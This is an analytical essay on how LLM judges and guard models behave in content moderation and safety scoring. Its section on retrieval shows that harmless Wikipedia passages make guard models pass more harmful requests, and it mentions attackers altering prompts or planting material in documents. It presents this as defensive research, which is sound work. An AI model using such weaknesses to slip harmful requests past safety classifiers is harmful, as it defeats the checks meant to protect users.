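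Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to relying on prompts of this kind. Moderators work out what a rule means by discussing difficult cases, and a community's norms change as they do so. If a model applies the rules instead, moderators may lose that expertise, or reword the rules to suit the model. The paper reports no experiment, but its argument fits the evidence that past decisions contain information missing from the written rules.

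### When moderators disagree

All these scores use a moderator's decision as the correct answer, but moderators in the same community sometimes overrule each other. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. They call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it.

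The paper reports that one in seven cases is disputed, but the 13.5% behind that figure is a share of actions. A disputed case involves at least two actions, so the 578,251 actions in disputed cases come from at most about 289,000 cases. That is no more than 8% of the roughly 3.7 million comments in the logs. But a second moderator probably never reviews most comments, so moderators would disagree more often if two of them reviewed every comment.

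In many of the disputes, a person is correcting a bot. In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot deleted a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". How much of the remainder is disagreement between people is unclear. Cases with only human moderators account for 54% of the disputed actions, but only 8% of the sequences began and ended with a human.

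Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models each comment with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove it. They took the last action in the log as the correct answer. The table shows macro-F1 scores for four of the models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for approvals and the F1 for removals, and a coin flip would score about 0.5.

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, bot involved |
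|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The models did no better than chance when human moderators disagreed with each other. Disagreement alone does not explain the pattern, because the models did just as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot. They also did nearly as well on disputed bot cases as on undisputed human decisions. Alipour and colleagues tested how well a trained classifier could predict each decision from the comment's text. The classifier did worse on the same two groups where the models did no better than chance, which suggests that the text often doesn't contain the reason for the decision. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs only because moderators had reviewed the whole discussion.

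Even in the easiest group, no model scored above 0.61. The 24 subreddits are mostly political or controversial, so models may do better elsewhere.

Disagreement also limits how well any judge can score. Suppose a share p of a community's moderators would remove a comment, and the correct answer is the decision of whichever one happened to see it. The best possible judge is then right with probability

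max(p, 1 − p)

and two moderators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.8, the best judge is right 80% of the time and two moderators disagree 32% of the time. A judge with 75% accuracy on such comments would be close to perfect, though its score would look mediocre. Estimating p requires several moderators to review the same comments independently, which logs of ordinary work don't provide.

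### The conversation as context

The comment above a reply can also change the reply's meaning. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia discussion pages in *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (2020). When annotators saw the parent comment, they rated some replies as more toxic and others as less toxic, but the researchers found no evidence that giving classifiers the parent comment made them more accurate. If context changes few labels, a classifier has few examples to learn from about how to use it.

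*PluRule* provides a more recent test with stronger models. Kachwala and colleagues added context in stages, always with the rules present:

| What GPT-5.2 saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The comment | 55.0% |
| + the discussion above it | 56.2% |
| + the original post | 57.3% |
| + labels showing who wrote what | 57.7% |
| + images | 57.6% |

The design probably understates the value of context. The team paired each violating comment with a compliant one that shared as much of the same discussion as possible, so the model could seldom distinguish them by the discussion alone and had to work out how each comment related to it.

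Context can also change verdicts without making them more accurate. Given all the context in the table, Qwen3-VL 4B, a much smaller model, identified more violations (32.6%, up from 24.1%) but cleared fewer compliant comments (64.3%, down from 75.1%). Its accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

### Swapping only the community

Most of this evidence compares different comments in different communities. Khare and colleagues found that 11.7% of comments about India–Pakistan crises split voters in general-audience subreddits, compared with 4.7% in India-aligned ones. The rate differed far more between these two groups of subreddits than between comments that Perspective scored as toxic and other comments. But people write different things in r/worldnews and r/india, so the figures don't show how voters in each would respond to the same comment.

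To settle this question, an experiment would need to keep the comment the same and change only the community's name or rules. A search found no such study from 2025 or 2026. Kim and colleagues came closest. They had ChatGPT judge the same comments with and without the community's name, but they did not swap one community for another or report how many verdicts changed. *Handle with CARE* (2026) gives models the same news post with and without a subreddit's name, but asks them to write a typical reaction instead of judging a comment. Other related experiments change a judge's safety policy, but don't involve a community with its own habits.

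Such an experiment should use comments that are on topic in both communities. A remark about Utah would be off topic if moved from a travel forum to r/Games, and a changed verdict would show only that the judge had detected the mismatch. r/india, r/pakistan and r/worldnews often discuss the same event at the same time, so they are a good source of comments.

Each request to the judge should also contain only one comment, because neighbouring comments could change its decisions in ways that look like effects of the community. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that grading Chinese comments in batches of 16 instead of one at a time changed 9.2% of decisions on one dataset and 10.7% on another. Rerunning the same batches changed under 2%.

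Swapping the name and the rules separately would help to identify what the judge relies on:

| What changes the verdict | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither | The judge applies one general standard everywhere |
| The name only | The judge relies on what it associates with the community |
| The rules only | The judge applies the written rules and may miss unwritten norms |
| Both | The judge combines the two, and pairing one community's name with the other's rules would show which prevails |

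An invented name attached to real rules would be a useful control, since the judge could not have learned anything about that community.

To find out whether the changes are warranted, researchers would need to ask several moderators from each community whether they would remove each comment if it were posted there. They could then compare the change in the judge's score between communities with the change in the share of moderators who would remove the comment. If the judge's scores reflect each community's norms, the two changes should correlate across comments. A judge that applies a blanket stereotype would instead change every comment's score by about the same amount. For example, when told that a comment was posted in r/RoastMe, it might become equally lenient towards a joke about someone's haircut and a threat to find out where they live.

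## Guard models given extra documents, explanations or a different policy

Developers can give a judge other text along with the message it has to assess, such as a community's rules. Many chatbots also search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A guard model that screens the combined message may read several pages of Wikipedia along with a one-line request. Harmless documents don't make a harmful request safer, so they shouldn't change the verdict. But a new safety policy or an explanation of an unfamiliar word can be a good reason to change it.

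### Harmless documents beside a request

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* reports an experiment with 6,795 harmful requests from seven public collections. For each request, a keyword search picked the five best matches from about 28 million passages of English Wikipedia, each at least 1,000 characters long. Five guard models judged the request with and without the passages. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general language models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guard models.

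In a second test, eight language models answered the requests with the passages included, producing 54,179 replies. The guard models judged each reply twice, once after the plain request and once after the request with its passages. The researchers also repeated the first test with 1,569 harmless requests that look dangerous, a kind that guard models often block by mistake.

| What the guard models judged | Average flip rate | Share of flips from right to wrong |
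|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10.9% | 72% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 8.4% | 64% (of 150 that the researchers checked) |
| Harmless requests | About 14% | 33% |

On harmful requests, the flip rate ranged from 3% to 24%, and the share of requests that the guard models wrongly passed as safe rose by an average of 7.3 points. Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of that rise. It flipped on 24% of the requests, and 90% of those flips were wrong, so its share of missed requests rose by a net 19 points or so. The other four models flipped on an average of about 7.6% of the requests.

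The researchers set the temperature to zero but don't report rerunning the models on unchanged input, so some of the flips may be noise. But noise alone would correct about as many verdicts as it made wrong, so it can't explain why 72% of the flips went from right to wrong.

On harmless requests, the passages again moved verdicts towards "safe", so most flips corrected false alarms instead of introducing errors, as they had with harmful requests. The paper suggests that guard models associate encyclopedic text with safety, or that they default to "safe" when the input gets complicated. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asks for a verdict on the user's last message, and nearly all of that message is harmless once five passages are attached.

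Flips on replies were less one-sided. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand, including 50 on replies to harmless requests, and 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". The documents therefore caused new false alarms as well as new misses. Llama Guard 3 was an exception. Only a third of its 30 checked flips on replies to harmful requests were wrong, so the documents apparently corrected more mistakes than they caused.

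### Number of documents, relevance and attempted fixes

A single passage flipped many verdicts, and further passages raised the flip rate only slightly for most models. The paper concludes that the number of documents is probably not the main cause, which holds for the flip rate but not for the direction of the flips. With one passage, about half of Llama Guard 3's and Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful requests were wrong (50.4% and 55.1%), close to what noise would produce. With ten passages, 75.1% and 94.7% were wrong, even though Llama Guard 3 flipped about as often as before.

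The relevance of the documents had a mixed effect. Replacing the search results with random Wikipedia passages made flips on requests rarer for three models and more common for the other two. On replies, random passages lowered the flip rate of four models by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Perhaps passages on the same subject as the reply influence the models more than unrelated ones. Searching by meaning instead of keywords produced fewer flips but did not eliminate them.

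The researchers tried two fixes. The first, letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer, cut its flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on replies. GPT-oss-20B often used up its token allowance while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases.

The second fix was a new prompt that told the guard models to ignore retrieved passages. It reduced flips on replies for all five models and on requests for three. But for four of the five models, it raised the share of request flips that were wrong. Telling the models to ignore the passages evidently does not have the same effect as leaving them out.

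Developers can leave retrieved documents out when screening requests by running the guard model before the search. Someone could still plant harmful material in the documents, so a system may also need to screen them, which it can do separately.

### Explanations of unfamiliar words

Alloula and colleagues tested material that a judge ought to use. Their two steps, reading a text and applying a policy to that reading, can be written as

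verdict = g(h(text), policy)

The function h assigns the text a harm category and a severity level, and g uses these to label it "safe" or "unsafe". For example, "women have historically been discriminated against" falls under violence and hate, but its severity is low because it is neutral information. It is therefore safe under the researchers' standard policy.

Each step has its own measure, and both measures are flip rates:

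- **Context-sensitivity** is the share of texts whose verdict changes when the judge also receives information about the text.
- **Steerability** is the share of texts whose verdict changes when the judge receives a different policy.

The researchers tested 13 judges. Ten were general language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were guard models, including Llama Guard 4.

To test context-sensitivity, annotators wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, close to when the training data for many of the judges ended. They intended the prompts to be impossible to judge without knowing the new term, and wrote a short explanation of each. One explanation defines "Bombakhalas" as something crazy that is about to finish.

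The explanations raised the judges' F1 by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. One can calculate F1 directly from counts of right and wrong verdicts:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A gain of 0.06 in F1 can come from about seven extra correct verdicts. Of the 194 prompts, 61 were unsafe. A judge that flagged 40 of the unsafe prompts and 30 of the safe ones would have an F1 of 0.61. If explanations led it to flag four more unsafe prompts and three fewer safe ones, its F1 would rise to 0.67.

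The effect varied widely between models. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with explanations. Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command A improved enough to compete with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a short glossary may be a cheap substitute for a stronger judge.

Explanations brought no consistent benefit on a second set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. About half of those prompts required local knowledge, but the judges may already have had it. Verdicts changed more often on prompts with rare words. The researchers interpret this using Bayes' rule, with the judge's training supplying the prior belief and the explanation supplying the evidence.

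Suppose, for example, that an explanation is nine times as likely to accompany an unsafe prompt as a safe one. A judge that initially gave the prompt a 30% chance of being unsafe should raise its estimate to 79% and change its verdict, while a judge that started at 2% should go only to 16% and keep its verdict. Some reluctance to change a verdict is therefore reasonable. But a reliable definition of a word is usually much stronger evidence than the explanation in this example, and should override a guess about the word's meaning.

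### Flips that averages hide

In the same study, irrelevant explanations taken from other prompts in the set caused no notable drop in F1. The paper describes judges as robust to irrelevant context, which seems to contradict the experiment with Wikipedia passages. Most of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

F1 can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose irrelevant text makes the earlier judge, which had 40 hits, 21 misses and 30 false alarms, more lenient, so that it loses four hits and eight false alarms. Twelve verdicts have flipped, or 6% of the total, yet F1 is still 0.61. The Wikipedia passages similarly increased misses on harmful requests and reduced false alarms on harmless ones. That experiment reported the two kinds of request separately, so the drop in false alarms could not offset the rise in misses.

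Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found a similar pattern outside safety. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam and trivia questions and compared each model's accuracy on every question with and without them. On one set of trivia questions, Mistral Large 3's overall accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, but its chance of answering a given question correctly changed by an average of 9.6 points, after a correction for noise. Accuracy fell by 51.6 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions and rose on some others.

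Accuracy changed on different questions for different models, so removing a few confusing questions would not solve the problem. A model's uncertainty about a question was modestly related to the size of the change in its accuracy, but hardly related to whether accuracy rose or fell. Zhang and colleagues tested question answering, so their figures don't apply directly to safety verdicts. However, they show that irrelevant text can change many individual answers without much effect on average accuracy.

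The flips that Alloula and colleagues counted also fit this account. Judges kept their verdicts on over 70% of the multilingual prompts, and flips were about twice as common on the prompts with new slang. The paper calls the changes a very small percentage, but the flip rate on the multilingual prompts could be almost 30%, well above the 10.9% that the Wikipedia passages caused. Some of these flips followed irrelevant explanations, and the judges that changed their verdicts most after relevant explanations also tended to do so after irrelevant ones. Nvidia's Nemotron guard model changed its verdicts most in both cases.

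High context-sensitivity is therefore not necessarily a good sign. A judge may be using the new information, or its verdicts may change in response to any extra text. Subtracting the flip rate for irrelevant explanations from the flip rate for relevant ones would help distinguish these cases.

The experiments also differed in ways that could produce real differences in robustness. A shuffled explanation is a sentence or two placed after the prompt, while five Wikipedia passages add at least 5,000 characters to the message the guard model assesses. Only two judges, GPT-oss-20B and Llama Guard 4, appeared in both studies.

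### A different safety policy

Alloula and colleagues measured steerability by changing the policy while keeping the texts fixed. The standard policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It allows neutral information about all of these subjects except child sexual abuse, which is always unsafe. One altered policy made everything about self-harm safe and everything about sexual content unsafe. A stricter one made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, including the question "Where can I find resources on self-harm?"

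On the multilingual prompts, judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts when the new policies required them to change over 15%. Even if every change was correct, they made less than a third of the required changes. With no policy at all, their accuracy stayed within two points of its level with the standard policy. The judges had apparently learned a similar standard in training and mostly continued to apply it.

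A high score on an ordinary safety benchmark doesn't show whether a guard model follows the policy it is given. If the policy matches the model's default judgments, the model will give the same verdicts whether it follows the policy or ignores it. Finding out requires testing the model with a policy that departs from the usual one.

The researchers then removed the safety wording and asked judges to sort the same texts into classes "1" and "2" under equivalent definitions. Steerability more than doubled. The table shows the accuracy of the verdicts on the multilingual data, calculated for each class and then averaged, so guessing would score 50%.

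| Policy | Labels | Prompts alone | Prompts with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Safe or unsafe | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| Standard | 1 or 2 | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | Safe or unsafe | 57.5% | 68.9% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 1 or 2 | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Any mention unsafe | Safe or unsafe | 54.1% | 68.4% |
| Any mention unsafe | 1 or 2 | 55.9% | 49.4% |

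For the first altered policy, the new labels brought accuracy on prompts back to its usual level. For the strict policy, they barely improved accuracy on prompts, and accuracy on replies fell to chance. Across the datasets, the numbered labels improved accuracy under an altered policy in eight of ten comparisons. So more flips usually meant better compliance, but not always.

The prompt's layout changed along with the labels. The prompt with numbered classes states which content belongs in each class for every subject. In the safety version, the judge has to work out the severity first and then look up what that severity means. The simpler layout could account for part of the improvement. But the two versions scored about the same under the standard policy, so layout alone probably doesn't explain a gain of more than ten points.

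Another check used a deliberately absurd policy under which any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. Most judges were over 95% accurate on texts about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects such as black holes, so they could follow an unfamiliar policy. Most also labelled the multilingual prompts safe under this policy, even the dangerous ones. The exceptions included the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya, which got between 15% and 45% wrong.

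Most of the judges labeled dangerous content safe when the policy was about football, but they had more trouble with policies that resembled the familiar one and differed in only a few lines. A general bias against calling dangerous content safe therefore doesn't seem to fully explain why judges fail to follow new policies. Words such as "self-harm" and "unsafe" may cause a judge to apply the standard it learned in training and miss the new policy's unusual details.

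Whether low steerability is a fault depends on who writes the policy. If a newspaper needs a guard model to allow descriptions of violence, a model that applies its own standard is a poor fit. But if an attacker can alter the prompt, the guard model should still classify bomb instructions as unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to false or irrelevant information.

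Judges that followed one altered policy tended to follow the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability did not correlate significantly with context-sensitivity or accuracy. The paper cites this in support of treating reading and applying a policy as separate steps. But with 13 judges, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

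### The same rule in a longer list

Judges that barely respond to a changed policy can still be influenced by other rules presented alongside the one they are applying. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assessed 500 conversations between a user and an AI system, first against each rule separately and then against all 57 in one response. The researchers ran every request five times to separate real differences from noise.

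Depending on the judge, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9% to 78.9%) had a significantly different violation rate when the judge saw the rule alone than when it saw the full set. Almost all the differences were towards fewer violations with the full set. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI system said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this response broke the rule about regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violations when it saw all the rules.

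Some of this leniency may be warranted. A long answer can break the rule "be concise and conversational" when that is the only rule, but be acceptable when another rule asks for thoroughness. Lawyers also interpret each provision of a statute in light of the others. Many of the largest shifts did involve rules of style. The argument is weaker for a rule against an AI system pursuing goals that nobody gave it, because rules about warmth or curiosity don't make such goals more acceptable. All six judges applied that rule more leniently within the full set too.

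Lack of attention could be another cause. Gemma 4 31B wrote an average of about 1,600 tokens of reasoning when it judged the full set of rules, or roughly 28 per rule, which is enough for about a sentence on each. A judge given a single rule has more room to reason about it and find a problem.

Liao and colleagues also compared the overall verdict with the separate ones. If breaking any rule counts as a violation, then

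verdict on the full set = strictest verdict on any single rule

Judges failed this test on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of that increase arises because more rules give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its single-rule verdicts, it will report at least one violation in about 2% of conversations with two rules and 44% with 57 (1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 0.44). If it then correctly found no violation when given the full set of rules, it would count as inconsistent in all of those conversations. The study has no independent record of which conversations broke the rules, so it can't establish which of two conflicting verdicts was wrong.

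The researchers tried three remedies. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three judges more consistent and two less so. Training was more effective. When they rewarded Gemma 4 31B for overall verdicts that matched its separate ones, its inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. This training treats the separate verdicts as correct, so if those are too strict, the judge learns to be too strict about everything. The third remedy was to rewrite the rules, adding exceptions and an explicit order of priority. With the two best rewrites, 17.8% and 21.4% of the new test conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% became inconsistent.

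### The circumstances of a request

Who is asking, and why, can change whether an answer is safe. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how such context affects people's judgments. It pairs each of 450 problematic requests with two contexts, one that should make answering safe and one that should not. The contexts follow the theory of contextual integrity, in which whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who shares it with whom and under what conditions. About 21 people judged each pairing of request and context, and the context had a substantial and highly significant effect on their verdicts.

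Seven language models judged the same 900 combinations and agreed with the human majority on 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of them, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. A judge that ignored the context would give a request the same verdict in both contexts, so it would be wrong in one of them whenever the majority's verdict changed. It could reach 78% only if the majority's verdict stayed the same for more than half of the requests. The judges therefore probably used the context to some extent. Where the models disagreed with people, the commercial ones stood out for their verdicts in the safe contexts.

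That result is better than one might expect from judges that mostly ignored altered policies. Realistic context may work better because the judge can use it to apply a standard it already has. If a model has learned that a toxicologist may ask about poisons, it can apply that standard when told that the user is a toxicologist. But a policy that says neutral information about self-harm is now unsafe requires the model to drop its existing standard.

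The results were much worse when the danger came from an ordinary request. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) paired 157 user profiles with 1,507 instructions that they considered harmful only for the user they were paired with. Ordering beer, for example, is unremarkable for most adults but risky for someone who is pregnant or has an alcohol use disorder. They also included 429 cases in which a user with no relevant condition or criminal record gave such an instruction.

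Three versions of Llama Guard were among the 18 models tested:

| Guard model | Flagged when harmful for this user | Flagged when harmless for this user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 4.4% | 10.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.8% | 5.6% |

None of them flagged the harmful cases appreciably more often than the harmless ones, so there is no sign that the profile informed their verdicts. The higher rates in the last column may be due to different mixtures of instructions in the two sets, so they don't show that the profile pushed verdicts in the wrong direction. All three flagged between 17% and 20% of the harmful instructions related to crime but almost none of those related to physical health.

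The guard models may have been following their own policies. A list of harms such as violence, fraud and sexual content doesn't obviously cover selling beer to a pregnant woman. Some of the labels are also disputable. The benchmark counts helping a depressed user buy margarita ingredients as unsafe, but many people would call a refusal patronising. A low score here reflects both a failure to use the profile and a different view of what a guard model is for.

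The other 15 models had to respond to the user instead of classifying the request, so their refusals are less direct evidence about judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8% of the harmful instructions. When In and colleagues had it list what this particular user should avoid before responding, it refused 83.5% and also fulfilled slightly more of the harmless instructions. The average refusal rate across the 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, so most of them gained little from the extra step.

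Adding harmless Wikipedia passages flipped 24% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts on the same harmful requests. Yet the model was one of two judges that did markedly worse than the rest when the policy made ball sports unsafe, a task that requires little more than recognising a mention of football. A single flip rate isn't enough to describe such a judge, so developers need to know what share of the required changes it makes and, separately, how often it changes its verdict for no good reason.

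## What uneven verdicts do to training, moderation and safety scores

If a reward model takes a tenth of a point off every answer to a question written in African American English (AAE), a chatbot trained with it may turn out exactly the same, because training compares answers to the same question with each other. But a newspaper that screens comments with a toxicity classifier compares each comment's score with a fixed cut-off. If the classifier adds a tenth of a point to every comment in AAE, the newspaper could hold back several times as many harmless comments from AAE speakers.

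### Offsets that cancel in preference training

Let r(x, y) be a reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. Suppose that something about the prompt, such as its dialect, adds an offset b(x) to the score of every answer. The gap between two answers, y₁ and y₂, is then

[r(x, y₁) + b(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + b(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the preference data don't determine any offset added to both scores. Some of the score differences that Yang measured between questions in two dialects may be offsets of this kind.

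The offset also has no effect on the ideal result of chatbot training. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution to this problem. The best possible chatbot gives answer y the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

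Here π_ref(y | x) is the answer's probability before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset b(x) multiplies every answer's term and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(b(x)/β), so the probabilities stay the same.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and offsets can make training noisier. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers have often removed the offset by shifting rewards to average zero for each prompt.

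A reward gap between two answers to the same prompt does not cancel out in training. If y₁ scores Δ more than y₂, training multiplies the odds of y₁ against y₂ by exp(Δ/β). Suppose two equally good answers were equally likely before training, but one scores 0.2 more because it is in standard English. If β is 0.1, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4, and an even split becomes 88% to 12%. If β is 0.4, the factor is only about 1.6. The effect of a reward gap on a chatbot therefore depends heavily on β. Mire and colleagues found this kind of gap in favor of standard English answers to the same prompt.

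The effect also depends on the starting odds. If a chatbot initially uses AAE in one reply out of 10,000, a factor of 7.4 in favour of AAE raises that to about one in 1,350, a change that someone reading the replies would probably not notice.

### The same offset at a cut-off

Score differences between community contexts do not cancel out when a developer discards training examples below a minimum reward or a platform removes comments above a toxicity cut-off, because both compare each score with a fixed number.

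In an invented example, a classifier's scores for harmless comments follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 is two standard deviations above the average, so the classifier flags 2.3% of harmless comments. If it adds 0.1 to the score of every comment from one group, the cut-off is only one standard deviation above that group's average, and it flags 15.9% of the group's harmless comments. The table also includes harmful comments, which have an average score of 0.6 and the same standard deviation.

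| Cut-off | Offset | Harmless comments flagged | Harmful comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | None | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The offset produces more false alarms but fewer misses. Sap and colleagues' Founta classifier showed the same combination for AAE tweets.

Raising the cut-off to 0.6 for everyone shrinks the difference in false alarms from 13.6 points to 2.1, but increases the ratio from 7 to about 17. Whether the platform has become fairer therefore depends on which measure it reports. At this cut-off, the platform also misses half of the harmful comments from the group without the offset.

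### From biased judgments to trained chatbots

A finished chatbot may perform differently across groups for reasons other than a biased judge. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared open models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. Each model had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one person gives hints and another guesses. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

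Before chatbot training, the models were right only about 5% to 8% of the time, whichever variety of English the players spoke. After training, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers without using a reward model. At that stage, the Mistral-based model OpenChat gained 36.3 points on American English, 27.9 on Nigerian English and 20.3 on Indian English. Preference training changed accuracy much less, though it significantly improved the model Zephyr on American English.

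Ryan and colleagues also found a reward model whose bias barely affected the chatbot trained with it. They gave the Starling reward model 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. It rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States, and its ranking correlated strongly with Gallup polls of Americans (0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll). The chatbot did not share these preferences, and its ranking stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. The researchers' explanation is that such questions seldom or never came up in training, so the reward model had few or no answers to score on them.

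In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) separate what a chatbot writes from what its training favoured. They studied ten families of open models whose developers had released a copy from every training stage. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and measured how much the replies adopted features of the user's variety. A score of 0 means the user's variety made no difference to the reply, and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did.

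Replies became more standard for almost everyone. In the 7B version of Ai2's OLMo-2, the figure for British spelling fell from 0.171 before chatbot training to 0.058 after preference training, and the figure for African American English fell from 0.022 to almost zero. An audit of the replies alone would suggest that training had treated the two groups of users much the same.

To see what preference training had favoured, the team measured how it changed the probability of each reply in pairs with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English. After adjustment for length and starting probability, training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten families. The average difference was 0.020 per token in the natural logarithm of probability, which adds up to 2 over a 100-token reply, or a factor of about 7.4 in the odds.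 Low starting odds could explain why replies look uniform despite this difference.

This evidence is limited partly because it compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary, and a model might treat "colour" differently from a missing verb for reasons unrelated to prestige. The team also chose the test that gave ten out of ten after registering its plans. The registered analysis pointed the same way in nine families, but its result was clearly above zero in only two. All ten families used DPO instead of a separate reward model. In at least two, GPT-4 had supplied the preferences, so an LLM judge's verdicts shaped their training, but the study does not trace the difference to those verdicts.

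Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested cause and effect directly. For each person, their models recommended either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers took preference labels that went against gender stereotypes and reversed a growing share of them. They trained reward models on these labels, used them to select the best of several candidate answers, and fine-tuned chatbots on those answers.

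With ordinary neural reward models, the chatbots recommended stereotypical jobs more often as the researchers reversed more labels. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which the chatbots weren't trained on. The reward models here scored answers to the kind of question on which they were biased, so this result doesn't contradict the Starling one. The experiment shows that bias in labels can reach a chatbot through a reward model, but not how much bias existing reward models pass on, because the researchers created this bias themselves and selected answers from fixed sets instead of using reinforcement learning.

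### Safety scores that depend on the judge

A safety test publishes a judge's verdicts as a number, usually the share of a model's replies judged harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much that number depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every reply under each of 12 judge prompts.

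All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour. Half asked the judge to assess each claim in the reply separately, and half asked for one overall assessment. Within each half, some prompts told the judge it was an expert and others used neutral language. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest range from rewording alone |
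|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

The last column compares only prompts with the same structure and the same kind of introduction, so rewording accounts for most of the variation. For five of the six models, the third wording gave the highest rate in every combination. Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" may have made the judge stricter. But half of the third wordings had no such introduction and still gave high rates, so something else is probably the cause.

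The harmful rate for copyright varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. It is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and many of these verdicts apparently depended on the judge's instructions.

The order of the models by harmful rate was fairly stable across prompts. On average, switching from one prompt to another reversed the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The least stable pair was GLM-5 and Sonnet, whose order varied between prompts in 83.6% of resampled versions of the data. In the original data, however, Sonnet had the higher harmful rate under only two prompts, by at most 1.8 points.

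Across prompts, the size of the differences between models varied more than the models' order. Kimi and GPT-4.1 both had a harmful rate of 3.9% under one prompt, but under another Kimi's was 17.7% and GPT-4.1's was 5.2%. Depending on the prompt, which benchmark reports often treat as a technical detail, a buyer might regard the two models as equally safe or Kimi as more than three times as harmful.

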